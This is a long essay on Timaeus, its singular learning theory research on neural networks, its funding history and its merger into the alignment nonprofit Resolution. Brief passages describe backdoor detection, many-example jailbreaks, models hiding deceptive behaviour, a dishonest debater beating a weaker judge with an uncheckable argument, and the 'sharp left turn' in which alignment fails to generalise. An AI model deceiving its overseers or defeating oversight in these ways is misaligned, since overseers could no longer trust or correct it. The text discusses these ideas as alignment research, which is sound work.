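Timaeus hired its first research assistants, including George Wang and Sai Niranjan, in time for its launch, and later advertised two more assistantships. For its 2025 vacancies, it asked for a degree in physics, mathematics, computer science or machine learning, but not for in-depth knowledge of SLT. Successful applicants would complete one or two paid four-hour tasks resembling the job. Newcomers could also enter the field through MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors. Hoogland had trained there, and by 2024 three MATS scholars had looked for stages of learning in other systems.

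There were few of these jobs. Timaeus had a team of six in February 2024 and eight a year later. In 2024 it said that its main bottleneck was a lack of senior researchers who could set a direction and lead projects. Its academic outreach was meant to relieve that shortage.

Later events had a wider scope. ODYSSEY, the second in the ILIAD conference series, took place in Berkeley from 25 to 29 August 2025. The organisers announced that they expected more than 100 researchers (ILIAD, 2025). Tickets were free, participants could propose and lead their own sessions, and the organisers planned peer-reviewed proceedings. The listed topics included SLT and agent foundations, and the confirmed guests included Garrabrant as well as Murfet and Hoogland.

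In November 2025 Murfet, the statistician Susan Wei and the mathematician Geordie Williamson ran a seminar programme at the University of Sydney for the many mathematicians who want to contribute to AI safety but "lack a clear entry point". After Murfet's introduction, Cole Wyeth spoke on Solomonoff induction, the theory of ideal prediction on which AIXI is based. People drawn to AI safety by SLT could therefore also hear about older questions concerning ideal reasoners.

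In June 2026, by contrast, Resolution's founders planned to hire experienced researchers, not people who still needed substantial mentoring. They acknowledged that this might reduce opportunities for younger researchers, since the senior people they hired might otherwise have led other groups. Two months later, Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* appealed to theorists who agreed "with the need to move quickly on alignment". Gillen writes that the agent foundations team will also recruit experienced researchers first, but will take on interns and junior researchers later.

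### Why people accepted

Mathematicians could start work on SLT without accepting a speculative theory of alignment. The theorems already existed, and statisticians were using one of Watanabe's criteria to choose between models. A good result about learning coefficients would contribute to statistics even if the alignment programme failed. Physicists also had a familiar starting point, since their training covered free energy and phase transitions. In *Embryology of AI*, a 2025 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Murfet said it was unsurprising that many physicists were turning to learning machines, given the deep connections between physics and learning theory.

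Murfet also had a university research group, where students could work on the theory for a degree. Liam Carroll wrote his master's thesis under him in 2021, on phase transitions in neural networks. By 2024 Carroll was an AI safety researcher at the Gradient Institute, in a post that Timaeus helped to fund (Gradient Institute, 2024). The students' work also gave Timaeus results to show from the start. Papers by two Melbourne doctoral students, Edmund Lau's on estimating learning coefficients and Zhongtian Chen's on polygons in a toy model, were mostly or entirely complete before Timaeus launched.

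Garrett Baker's *My hopes for alignment* (2023) is the fullest account by a recruit. Baker had long thought that using mathematics for alignment was "essentially a non-starter". He expected MIRI's approach to take too long. He admired Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism but thought it rested on too many speculative assumptions, and he was uneasy that nobody had built working examples of the agents it describes.

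Baker went to the Berkeley summit and then tried some of the methods himself, with poor results. As he remembered it, one of the quantities his project estimated varied too much to show any relationship with another. He decided that SLT, like infra-Bayesianism, was a lot of mathematics with little connection to real systems, and he stopped following it for several months.

A hackathon project brought Baker back. Over a weekend, Nina Rimsky and Dmitry Vaintrob had measured the learning coefficient of a network that learns modular addition. The coefficient rose as the loss suddenly fell, as the theory had led Baker to expect. He called it the most beautiful confirmation of a theoretical prediction in his lifetime. He later became first author of the paper that introduced susceptibilities.

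Baker turned away from the theory because of experiments and later returned because of them, which is better evidence of their importance than a general remark that he liked empirical work. But an experiment can persuade someone without settling whether the theory is right, and Vaintrob himself later counted modular addition among the theory's failures.

Another of Baker's reasons was that very few people were developing the theory, so he thought his own effort would count for more. Beyond measuring networks, he hoped someone would eventually extend the theory to reinforcement learning and prove how far a machine's values could differ from those of a human brain. SLT could thus attract someone who still wanted the kind of guarantee that the older theoretical programmes had sought.

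The mathematics also put people off. *My trip to NeurIPS 2025*, written by someone who had recently joined Timaeus, describes meeting a surprising number of people at that large AI conference who knew of Timaeus or SLT. Several had tried the online material and decided it was too hard for them. SLT did reach mathematicians, but Murfet told Filan in 2024 that far more people with a machine learning background were interested in developmental interpretability than people with enough mathematics to develop the theory behind it.

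### Was it a migration?

If researchers had moved from agent foundations to SLT, some of the people in the new programme should have worked on the old one. In October 2023 Timaeus listed its core team and active collaborators on two forums, and the lists differed slightly. The table shows everyone on either list, and Baker. It leaves out advisers and the newly hired research assistants, whose backgrounds Timaeus did not describe. The last column gives the latest position that Timaeus, its successor or another institution has reported, with the year.

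| Person | Field or position before | Earlier alignment work | Latest reported position or work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Murfet | Algebraic geometry and logic, Melbourne | None | Founding team of Resolution (2026) |
| Jesse Hoogland | Theoretical physics; health technology | MATS; assistant in David Krueger's lab | Founding team of Resolution (2026) |
| Stan van Wingerden | Theoretical physics; algorithmic trading | None named | Founding team of Resolution (2026) |
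| Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel | Mathematics | Unclear | Strategy and outreach at Timaeus (2023) |
| Susan Wei | Statistics, Melbourne | None named | Co-organiser of the Sydney seminars (2025) |
| Calin Lazaroiu | Mathematical physics, Madrid and Bucharest | None named | Same (2023) |
| Simon Pepin Lehalleur | Mathematics, Amsterdam | None named | First author of *You Are What You Eat* (2025) |
| Tom Burns | Neuroscience, Brown University | None named | Same (2023) |
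| Edmund Lau | Doctoral student, Melbourne | None named | UK AI Security Institute (2025) |
| Zhongtian Chen | Doctoral student, Melbourne | None named | Same (2024) |
| Ben Gerraty | Doctoral student, Melbourne | None named | Same (2023) |
| Rohan Hitchcock | Doctoral student, Melbourne | None named | Same (2023) |
| Will Troiani | Doctoral student, Melbourne and Paris | None named | Same (2023) |
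| Liam Carroll | Mathematics, Melbourne | None named before his SLT thesis | Gradient Institute (2024) |
| Matthew Farrugia-Roberts | Master's student of Murfet's | Assistant in Krueger's lab | Independent researcher (2024) |
| Jake Mendel | AI safety | Independent research | Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation (2024) |
| Zach Furman | AI safety | Independent research | Timaeus (2024) |
| Rumi Salazar | AI safety | Independent research | Same (2023) |
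| Garrett Baker | AI safety | Alignment research | Research on susceptibilities (2025) |

None of the 19 is known to have left agent foundations for SLT. Baker comes closest, but he had given up on mathematical approaches before he became interested in SLT. Six came from other alignment work, and 12 appear to have been new to alignment. Gietelink Oldenziel is hard to classify because he was already asking about alignment when he wrote to Murfet.

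In 2023 the programme's newcomers came mainly from Murfet's own circle, and wider outreach had only just begun. Eight of the 12 came from the University of Melbourne, including Murfet himself; the other seven worked or had studied there. Only three of the 19 had a background in physics.

Murfet gave up a tenured post to work in AI safety, and van Wingerden, Lau and Carroll also took jobs in the field. Most of the other newcomers were still collaborating from university posts or doctoral programmes when Timaeus last described them, so "migration" is misleading even for the move from mathematics into AI safety.

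Agent foundations researchers later joined the same organisation, Resolution. Jeremy Gillen, Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Scott Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni formed a team there in 2026 to continue agent foundations work, not to take up SLT.

The sample has serious limits. Timaeus drew up the lists itself, and they describe a programme that was only a few months old. Timaeus's short descriptions may omit earlier alignment work. Mendel, Furman and Salazar already had links with Timaeus when it called them AI safety researchers, so they may have entered the field through SLT. The lists also exclude most of the 180 or so people at the Berkeley summit, including anyone who lost interest, and nearly everyone who arrived after 2023.

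So few people worked on agent foundations that even a real migration away from it might have involved only two or three people. We also can't tell from a count of departures whether SLT attracted newcomers who would otherwise have chosen agent foundations, which is a separate criticism of SLT.

### Could outreach speed up AI?

Scientists who learn how neural networks work could use that knowledge to make AI more powerful. At its launch, Timaeus acknowledged that both its research and its outreach carried this risk. It argued that scientists were already starting to think about AI risk as the danger became more visible, and that they would become interested anyway. In its view, the open questions were when they would start to contribute and what they would work on. Timaeus said that part of its mission was to help them contribute responsibly.

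This answer makes outreach look less harmful, but also less useful. If the same scientists would have come to alignment without Timaeus, it can take credit only for bringing them in sooner or pointing them towards better problems. It can also do harm by giving people an earlier start on skills that AI companies want. None of the latest positions in the table is at a company that builds frontier models, which is mildly reassuring, although many of the entries are old. But Timaeus gave talks at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so its ideas could reach AI developers without anyone changing jobs.

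In their Manifund proposal, the founders planned a confidential assessment of the risk that their work would speed up AI, and a fellowship for someone to study that risk. They thought the danger was quite low for the next year, were less confident about the longer term, and declined to describe how they thought the work could speed up AI. When a commenter on the launch announcement worried about publishing by default, the team replied that it decided whether to publish project by project. Timaeus did not mention the assessment or the fellowship in its February 2024 progress update.

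Murfet told Filan that he remained very uncertain about the risk from the research itself. He thought it depended on whether AI progress would stall. If companies can reach dangerous capabilities with their present methods, a better theory adds little to the danger. If they get stuck without a deeper understanding of learning, SLT could help them design better systems. He leaned towards thinking that capabilities needed almost no theory while alignment might need a lot, but said he would reconsider if progress stalled and theory looked likely to restart it. He also warned that a single theoretical advance can clarify many things at once, so his judgement might look foolish within six months.

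Filan pointed out that alignment could be stuck for lack of theory too. Theory is most attractive if it would unblock alignment but not capabilities, and most dangerous in the opposite case. If it would unblock both or neither, one has to compare how much it speeds up each. Nobody in the exchange had a method for that comparison.

Baker was more worried. He expected that discoveries about the inner workings of AI would tend to help capabilities more than alignment, because progress on capabilities is easier and more people work on it. He wanted researchers to choose projects whose results would be useful for alignment if they were useful at all. He was also concerned that Timaeus's outreach might take up too much time on academics who then contributed little to the theory.

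Resolution has since adopted a more open publishing policy than Timaeus described when it launched. Its founders intend to publish openly and quickly by default, after reviewing whether the work could also be used for harm.

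## How Timaeus was funded and became part of Resolution

Timaeus began with enough money for a six-month trial. In 2023 its founders, who then had no other funding, sought money on Manifund to find out whether developmental interpretability was viable. Four of Manifund's regrantors, experts who each get a budget to spend on projects they choose, gave a total of $143,200. Timaeus later reported that its first budget was $145,000, for a team of four.

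### From $145,000 to $2.5 million

One of the four regrantors, Evan Hubinger, had mentored Hoogland at MATS. In *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, written for Manifund, Richardson (2025) calls this the ideal case for the scheme, because Hubinger knew things about Hoogland that other donors could not. Richardson admits to a shallow understanding of the research and relies on the team's experience and on endorsements from Vanessa Kosoy and John Wentworth. Hoogland told Richardson that the money let the team start months earlier. Making the grant public also helped, because other funders could see who was backing the work and why. Richardson thinks Timaeus would probably have got its later grants anyway.

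Most of Timaeus's next funding came from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. He gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, where a panel rates applications and an algorithm turns the ratings into grants. For the second half of 2023, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) lists $426,000 for Timaeus, and another $29,400 from Lightspeed Grants, a parallel programme with Tallinn as its largest funder. The organisers of the Berkeley summit on SLT received $20,000. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists $343,000 for Timaeus in the following year's round.

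The fund lists the purpose of these grants as "general support" and gives no reasons for them. It says its process favours projects that at least one panel member is excited to fund, so a grant does not mean that the whole panel was convinced.

Around the middle of 2024, Timaeus returned to Manifund with *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, a request for $670,000 to cover eight months of work. Over half was for researchers' pay. Timaeus had already raised $800,000, enough to last until the end of the year. It received $80,680, or 12% of the amount requested.

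Adam Gleave, who runs the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, was one of the backers. He was impressed by how quickly Timaeus had built a team and how much it had produced. But he had not examined the research in depth, and said he did not understand SLT well enough to judge whether the approach could work. He was also somewhat sceptical of such theories, because he had seen other elegant approximations explain less than people had hoped. One example was the neural tangent kernel, which treats a very wide network as a much simpler model. He expected the team to notice and move on if SLT turned out to be a dead end. Gleave disclosed that he advised Timaeus informally and that Hoogland worked from FAR.AI's shared office.

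The largest sum came in January 2025, when Open Philanthropy, which advises the foundation Good Ventures on its giving, recommended two grants totalling $1,557,000. Good Ventures' *Timaeus — Operating Expenses* (2025) justifies the grants on the grounds that SLT might explain how training data and a network's design determine the way a model generalises, which "could lead to valuable applications in AI alignment". If Timaeus spent all the money in 2025, the grants covered about three-fifths of that year's budget.

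Later in 2025 Tallinn's fund recommended a further $276,000 for Timaeus. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) shows that $206,000 of this was a matching pledge, which Timaeus could collect only if other donors gave too. The fund gave applicants who accepted such pledges a boost in its calculations.

| Date | Source of money | Amount | Team size |
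|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | Manifund regrantors | $143,200 | 4 at the start |
| Second half of 2023 | Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightspeed Grants | $455,400 | 6 by February 2024 |
| Mid-2024 | Manifund, second proposal | $80,680 | 6.5 full-time posts |
| Second half of 2024 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $343,000 | Not given |
| January 2025 | Open Philanthropy | $1,557,000 | 8 in February 2025 |
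| 2025 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $276,000, of which $206,000 was conditional | Not given |
| Whole of 2025 | Budget from all sources | About $2.5 million | 8, with up to 12 planned |

The grants in the table total about $2.86 million if Timaeus collected the whole matching pledge, but the table is incomplete. The $800,000 that Timaeus had raised by mid-2024 included money from the Long-Term Future Fund and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which must have given roughly $200,000 between them. The UK AI Security Institute also paid for some of the work later.

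None of the published reasons for funding Timaeus mentions agent foundations. Funders supported it because they thought its kind of interpretability was promising and its team seemed able to deliver it. Both Gleave and Richardson said they could not assess the theory themselves, so the growth in Timaeus's budget is little evidence that SLT is right.

Hoogland reported in August 2026 on what had become of the four projects in the second proposal. The first fed into the overdue test of memorising against generalising, which Timaeus never published. The test had become less valuable because other researchers had independently taken up some of its main ideas. Some of what remained went into the work on compression.

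The second project was to detect backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. Timaeus did not build a detector, but someone else succeeded in a similar project using the Bayesian influence functions that Timaeus's researchers had helped develop. Timaeus did not attempt the third project, on jailbreaks that fill a long prompt with examples of bad behaviour. The fourth was to study whether a preference for simple solutions could help a model hide deceptive behaviour. This led to the argument about shortcuts in *You Are What You Eat* and later to patterning. Hoogland blamed the gaps on the missing funding and on priorities that changed during the research.

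### What agent foundations received

The Survival and Flourishing Fund also paid for agent foundations, so its records allow a rough comparison.

| Round | Timaeus | Agent foundations recipients |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, second half | $455,400 | Orthogonal, $713,000; James Payor, $266,000; "Jha Agent Foundations Research", $100,400 |
| 2024 | $343,000 | Sam Eisenstat's research, $103,000 |
| 2025 | $276,000 | Eisenstat's research, $593,000; John Wentworth, $258,000; Agent Foundations Field Network, $244,000; David Lorell, $230,000; Payor, $202,000; Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, $140,000 |

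The figures for 2023 include Lightspeed Grants. Orthogonal, a small group working on formal goals for AI, had overlapping awards, and its figure combines them using the fund's rule. Wentworth and Lorell work on natural abstractions, and Kosoy leads the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory.

Over the three rounds, the fund awarded about $2.85 million to the agent foundations recipients and about $1.07 million to Timaeus. Timaeus got more only in 2024, and in 2025 the agent foundations recipients were awarded six times as much as Timaeus. These records therefore show no sign that Tallinn's money moved from agent foundations to SLT.

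Timaeus was a single organisation that a large funder could support, while the agent foundations money went to individuals and very small groups, most of which received less than $300,000 at a time. Open Philanthropy's two grants to Timaeus totalled more than half of what the agent foundations recipients got from Tallinn's fund in three rounds.

The comparison depends heavily on which groups are counted. The table leaves out MIRI because by 2025 it worked mainly on policy and communications. MIRI was awarded $1,607,000 that year, mostly as a matching pledge. The table also leaves out the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, an Israeli group that combines theory with policy work and was awarded $339,900 in 2023 and $82,000 in 2025. Including both would widen the gap. The comparison also excludes what MIRI spent on its own Agent Foundations team before the team left in June 2024,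 and anything that other funders gave.

The choice of panel may have mattered too. Two of the six people on the main panel in 2025, Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon, were leaders of MIRI. The panel recommended $251,000 for Eisenstat, a former MIRI researcher, and $80,000 for Timaeus. The fund does not publish individual ratings, so outsiders cannot tell how Soares and Bourgon rated either application.

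### The founding of Resolution

In June 2026 Timaeus's leaders and part of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team launched a nonprofit called Sequent. They then discovered that a friend and former colleague had started a formal verification company with the same name about a month earlier, and two weeks after the launch they renamed the nonprofit Resolution. They say the new name comes from both a method for generating proofs in logic and the resolution of singularities, which Watanabe used to calculate learning coefficients.

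Four of Resolution's seven founders came from Timaeus: Murfet, Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi. The other three, Geoffrey Irving, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, came from the government institute, whose alignment team had run the £30 million Alignment Project. Irving, who leads Resolution's research, had been the institute's chief scientist and had earlier worked at Google Brain, OpenAI and DeepMind. By August, Hoogland was writing that Timaeus had merged into Resolution.

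Resolution aims for "higher confidence", before anyone trains a superintelligent system, that the system will be aligned. The founders would like a proof but expect to settle for much less. They want principled reasons to believe that good behaviour in situations people control, such as tests, will carry over to situations they don't. They think the AI companies' methods often work but give little warning of when they will fail.

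Irving gave an example when Tom Reed interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast about AI. Around 2022, he and his colleagues at DeepMind trained a model called Sparrow to answer factual questions without making racist remarks. They then trained it to write poetry too. It still avoided racism when answering questions, but it would write racist poems. Reed objected that more capable models should generalise better. Irving accepted that they probably do, but he thinks companies rely on this too heavily, since all their evidence comes from models that are not superintelligent.

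Resolution is looking for two sources of confidence. One is a better scientific understanding of deep learning, to which SLT is meant to contribute. The other is an asymptotic guarantee, a proof that a training method becomes acceptably safe with enough training and data. The founders hope to prove this under simplifying assumptions about training, then bring practice as close as possible to those assumptions. They do not expect to prove it for real neural networks.

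Much of the second kind of work concerns scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems that are better than people at the task. In one method, debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. Researchers hope that honesty is the best strategy. But when Beth Barnes tested debate at OpenAI, with people debating physics problems, a dishonest debater could win by making a false argument so complicated that neither side could find the flaw. Irving says there is still no good solution.

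The founders think that learning theory and scalable oversight could complement each other. They say that Timaeus's methods might show when to intervene in training but not what behaviour to aim for, and that oversight might supply that aim. A proof that debate has a safe equilibrium (a state in which neither debater gains by changing strategy) is useless if training never reaches that state, and learning theory might show whether it does.

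### One large organisation with separate divisions

Several small nonprofits already worked on alignment theory. Resolution argues that none had changed how companies train the largest models, and that doing so within two or three years needs more engineers than a small group can afford. If superintelligence is a few years away, groups that share ideas only every six months will do so only a handful of times before it arrives. A large organisation also gives funders a single place to send money. It can spread the cost of strong security over many projects, which may matter because AI companies might refuse to share their best models with outsiders who cannot protect them.

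The arguments about cost and security seem fairly strong. The claim that different areas of theory will help one another is harder to judge, because the founders' main evidence is their experience of working together. Most of the other interactions they describe have not happened yet.

They also saw a danger in size, because small teams do well partly by having a clear focus and a leader with strong opinions. Resolution therefore has a federated structure, in which each research area has a director with a lot of freedom over its direction, hiring and culture. The directors report to Irving. The founders wanted 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, up to ten times as many as Timaeus had in early 2025. Most would work in Berkeley, with others in London, Melbourne and elsewhere.

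The founders considered joining an AI company but decided against it because they want to be free to say so loudly if they find only obstacles to alignment. They also think that safety research at the companies has narrowed to a few approaches, most of them purely experimental, and that people who join to do something different get drawn into more urgent work.

SLT is a smaller part of this plan than it was of Timaeus's. At the launch, Resolution named five areas of interest: scalable oversight, learning theory, heuristic arguments (a way to estimate a model's behavior without a full proof), game theory, and personas (the characters a model can adopt). SLT was one of three topics under learning theory, and agent foundations was a topic under game theory.

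The list soon changed, and agent foundations became an area of its own. Irving told 80,000 Hours that the initial areas were learning theory, scalable oversight, complexity theory, personas, agent foundations and philosophy. The founders had said from the start that the final choice would depend on which research directors joined.

### The bet on automation

Resolution's founders expect most of their impact to come from using AI to do alignment research, which is the main reason they want so much money. They thought this had become realistic because AI agents had recently become good enough at coding to run experiments and AI models had begun to produce new mathematics.

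Irving argues that theory should be easier to automate than experimental work. AI models do best on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and computers can check proofs. Resolution says a proof is "worth a thousand experiments". Experiments still offer a second test, so researchers who use both have two ways to catch false progress.

That is true only of the statement someone has proved, as the gap between SLT's theorems and real training shows. The founders accept a version of this, writing that their theories will be simplified, so even a formal proof will need experiments to support it.

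They also acknowledge that the hardest part of mathematics may be choosing good definitions, and that AI models were still worse than the best researchers at judging which theorems and experiments were worthwhile. They plan to have experienced people make these judgements often and record them, partly so that models can learn from the data. Much of the early work would be more routine, such as having one company's model check the output of another's. The founders are not confident that any of this will succeed in time, even if the models are honest, and they cite *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis and colleagues, for the reasons it might not.

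### The $160 million grant

At the launch, the founders hoped to raise $100 million to $150 million. Two months later they announced $160 million from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Resolution says only six weeks passed between the first conversation and confirmation of the grant.

The base grant is $108 million. The other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs. The base includes a small budget for grants to other alignment researchers and to services the research community shares. Resolution plans to spend the rest on staff and computing, but not on training its own large models. It promises salaries well above those at universities and other nonprofits, but can't match the equity that AI companies offer.

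The $160 million is for the whole organisation, not just SLT, and the announcement does not specify how it will be divided between research areas or how many years it has to last. An equal split of the base grant among Irving's six areas would give learning theory $18 million, about seven times Timaeus's budget for 2025, and SLT would have to share that with other approaches. Nothing suggests that the split will be equal, and the same grant also has to cover security, operations and computing.

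Resolution also starts with only one funder, Coefficient Giving, whereas Timaeus had at least half a dozen. The founders intend to find others once they have shown that partly automated research works, and to raise at least ten times their original target if it works well. They expect much more money to become available from the OpenAI Foundation and from people who grow rich when Anthropic goes public.

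### The agent foundations team

Later in 2026, Jeremy Gillen announced that he, Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Scott Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni were forming an agent foundations team at Resolution. Gillen recommends Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* as the best explanation of why the team works on most of its topics.

The team named three current projects. The first is an attempt to explain what concepts are, building on a theory called condensation. The second, on trust and legitimacy, continues Demski's work on when an agent can rely on its successors. The third is a search for better foundations for game theory.

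Gillen says the team will continue "in the spirit of the MIRI Agent Foundations team". The work he says it wants to build on includes logical induction, tiling agents, corrigibility, Cartesian frames, infra-Bayesianism and two decision theories developed around MIRI, but not SLT. He wants to create new theory for understanding minds, so that people can reason precisely about how a superintelligence would behave after it has learned a lot, modified itself and dealt with other agents. He thinks AI researchers cannot reason this precisely about situations they have never seen, though engineers in most fields can.

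Curiosity is also part of the plan. Gillen believes that researchers who care only about preventing a catastrophe will tend to drift away from the deepest confusions, which are the ones they need to resolve. The founders had described the value of this work differently in their launch post, where they hoped to apply some of the deep ideas in agent foundations to existing language models, perhaps in combination with scalable oversight. The team could pursue both aims, but they might conflict if time is short.

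Gillen thinks his team's work, like most AI safety research, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and he generally gives a higher priority to delaying or stopping the race to build it. Irving also favours slowing down, and told 80,000 Hours that the right time to do so was "now", or already in the past. But Irving expects superintelligence within a few years and has designed Resolution to produce results before then, while Gillen's team hopes to keep adding to the knowledge that alignment will eventually need.

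Access to automation was one reason the team joined, although Gillen is unsure how much it will help. He also worried that tools that automate alignment research might make AI more capable in general, and so reduce the time left. His best guess is that Resolution will only make good use of existing models and avoid research that could improve them. He adds that joining is not a moral or technical endorsement of everything else at Resolution, and that he expects disagreements over priorities. Resolution plans to publish some of its discussions of the subject.

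## Which agent foundations questions the theory can express

SLT takes a model, its data and a loss or reward as given, and describes which solutions a Bayesian learner favours. So it can help with an agent foundations question only if someone can restate the question as one about what a learner will learn. The table shows whether this can be done for each of the six numbered questions and for value learning.

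| Question | What SLT has | Closest work |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Embedded agency | Results on parts of it | Theorems about learning programs and about agents trained by reward |
| 2. Logical uncertainty | Nothing | None |
| 3. Decision theory | Nothing | None |
| 4. Tiling | Nothing | A hope that a model's values could survive further training |
| 5. Corrigibility | Nothing | None |
| 6. Concepts and the world | A proposal | The idea that structure in a network mirrors structure in the world |
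| Value learning | A proposal | Garrett Baker's plan to derive the form that human values take |

### The sharp left turn

SLT comes closest to MIRI's concerns in Murfet's reading of a 2022 post by Nate Soares on the "sharp left turn". Soares argued that an AI's capabilities generalise further than its alignment. A system that meets new situations would then keep its skills but lose the good behaviour its developers had trained into it. Some critics objected to his comparison with evolution, which shaped humans to spread their genes without making them care about doing so. Murfet told Filan that this criticism partly misses the point, and restated the argument as a claim about data:

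1. Patterns in the training data determine which structures form inside the network.
2. Some patterns are deeper than others, because they explain more of the data. Soares's example is arithmetic, which helps to explain a huge variety of scenes.
3. Training writes deeper patterns more deeply into the model.
4. Reasoning and planning are deep patterns, whereas the behaviour that developers add through alignment training is shallower.
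5. When the data change, the shallower structures break first.

There is good evidence for step 1 in small models. In the patterning experiments, for example, induction heads almost never formed when training gave no weight to the repeated sequences they use. Step 2 is more of a definition than a claim.

For step 3, Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite work showing that deep networks without nonlinearities learn the strongest correlations between input and output earlier and more robustly than weaker ones. Theorists have found a similar pattern in infinitely wide networks. The stages of training in small transformers also fit the pattern.

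Most of this evidence concerns the order in which networks learn patterns, but step 5 depends on how well those patterns last. Patterns learned early don't always last. Liam Carroll's transformers, for example, learned a general method for regression problems and later replaced it with one that relied on memory. The order also fits the argument poorly, because small language models begin by learning which token tends to follow which, and that isn't really the kind of capability that worried Soares.

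Murfet offered step 4 only as a possibility. Someone could argue the opposite, since much of the text that language models learn from expresses human approval or disapproval, which might make values a deep pattern too.

Step 5 has the least support. Watanabe's theorems assume that new data come from the same distribution as the training data. Murfet said that SLT would need new quantities, alongside λ, to measure how well each structure survives a change in the data. He hoped to find them in the mathematics of how singularities deform, but called the whole account a "motivating story" without much support at the time. Susceptibilities have since provided part of what he wanted, but only for small changes in the data, and a sharp left turn would involve a large one. In the parentheses experiment, a large change in the data moved one learning coefficient in the opposite direction to the prediction.

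SLT's argument about shortcuts is firmer, but it concerns a different failure, one that more data from the same source would eventually correct. In a sharp left turn, the model may fully learn the intended behaviour and then lose it when its circumstances change.

### Why simple does not mean short

SLT is connected to embedded agency through Solomonoff induction, AIXI's prediction method. This method gives a K-bit program a prior weight of about 2^(−K). Paul Christiano, Evan Hubinger and other alignment researchers have used such priors to think about what neural network training might produce, including models that deceive their trainers.

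Murfet told Filan that it is wrong to treat the bias of Bayesian learning as a preference for short descriptions. He did not think Christiano or Hubinger would call their arguments watertight, but he accepted them as a good reason to run experiments. He also agreed with critics such as Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope that people could draw overconfident conclusions from the arguments.

His own post, *Simple versus Short* (2024), makes the point with programs that a computer sometimes misreads. The computer is a universal Turing machine, an idealised machine that can run any program written on its tape. It may read each symbol of the code several times during a run, with a small probability of misreading it each time. These probabilities are the model's parameters, and an ordinary program is the point where they are all zero. The learner must infer the code from inputs and slightly noisy outputs.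 With that noise, the excess loss grows as the square of the probability that misreadings make the output wrong.

If a single misreading of a symbol can spoil the answer, the probability of a wrong answer is roughly proportional to w. The excess loss is then proportional to w², so the symbol adds 1/2 to λ. If it takes two misreadings of the symbol to spoil the answer, the probability is proportional to w² and the excess loss to w⁴, so the symbol adds only 1/4.

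The table compares the weights of three programs that all give the right answers when read correctly. In the fragile program, misreading any symbol can make the answer wrong, and each symbol affects the answer in a different way. The two sturdy programs still give the right answers after any single misreading. The weights are relative to the fragile program, assume that each symbol is one bit, and use only the leading terms of the free energy formula.

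| Program | Symbols | λ | Weight by length alone | Posterior weight after 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile | 10 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Sturdy | 10 | 2.5 | 1 | 10 billion |
| Longer and sturdy | 15 | 3.75 | 1/32 | 100,000 |

Solomonoff induction would always give the two programs of equal length the same probability, because they make the same predictions. It would always make the fragile program 32 times as probable as the longer one. But in the model with misreadings, the sturdy programs' advantage keeps growing with the data. Even if we also penalised the longer program for its extra length, it would be about 3,000 times as probable as the fragile one after 10,000 examples.

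A program needs some way to correct its errors, which the example leaves out. It could run a calculation three times and take a majority vote, but the machine might also misread the code that counts the votes. *Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2025) proves in general that if misreadings can affect d parameters and the program corrects any C of them, then λ is at most d/(2(C + 1)). Both this bound and the table apply only when the machine cannot misread the rest of the code.

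Murfet and Troiani also work through a program that decides whether a string of As and Bs contains an A. Its code has six rules, and there are 30 ways to misread an entry. They ran it for two steps on the six strings of one or two letters. For 24 of the 30, a single misreading never changed the answer. The effects of the other six overlap, so the loss curves upwards in only four of the 30 directions. One of the four corresponds to the rule that keeps the machine in its "accept" state after it has found an A, which the program clearly needs. If only the 24 harmless misreadings are possible, λ is at most 6, whereas a regular model with 24 parameters would have a λ of 12.

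The geometry can also reveal how a program is organised. If a program sorts its inputs into two groups and handles each with a separate piece of code, an error in one piece can't affect the inputs that the other handles. The matrix of curvatures therefore has zeros wherever it pairs an entry from one piece with an entry from the other.

Others have questioned program length as a measure of simplicity without using SLT. *K-complexity is silly; use cross-entropy instead* argues that a function is also simple if many programs compute it, and proposes a measure that counts all of them. Murfet and Troiani also distinguish between programs that compute the same function, because these can have different geometry and the posterior can then favour one over another.

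This contributes to the theory of ideal induction, which agent foundations uses as a starting point. It also avoids AIXI's uncomputability, because the programs have a fixed size and run for a fixed number of steps. It is unknown whether neural networks share the preference for error correction. Murfet suggests that "backup heads", attention heads that take over a task when another head stops working, may be a sign that they do.

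Ideal induction may also help with changing data. Wherever the data come from, the total loss of a Bayesian learner that mixes many hypotheses exceeds that of any one hypothesis by at most the negative logarithm of that hypothesis's prior weight. *From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) connects SLT with ideal induction and derives an upper bound on the prediction error of Bayesian neural networks, which holds even when the new data differ from the training data. A limit on total loss would still not be enough for safety, because it does not determine when the errors occur. A system could make one disastrous mistake soon after its release and stay within the limit.

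### Agents that learn from reward

The work on programs concerns learners that predict but do not act. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* extends Watanabe's formula to agents trained by reward. Its measure of loss is regret, the difference between the reward that the best available policy would expect and the reward that the agent's own policy expects. If G is a policy's regret and n is the number of episodes of experience, the free energy is

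F ≈ nG + λ log n

An agent's actions affect the data it sees, so the theory reweights each episode by how much more or less likely it would have been under the policy being assessed than under the policy that generated it. The learner's posterior is also partly a choice, because Bayes' rule does not specify how to turn rewards into probabilities. The researchers use a principle from control theory that makes a policy's weight fall exponentially with its regret.

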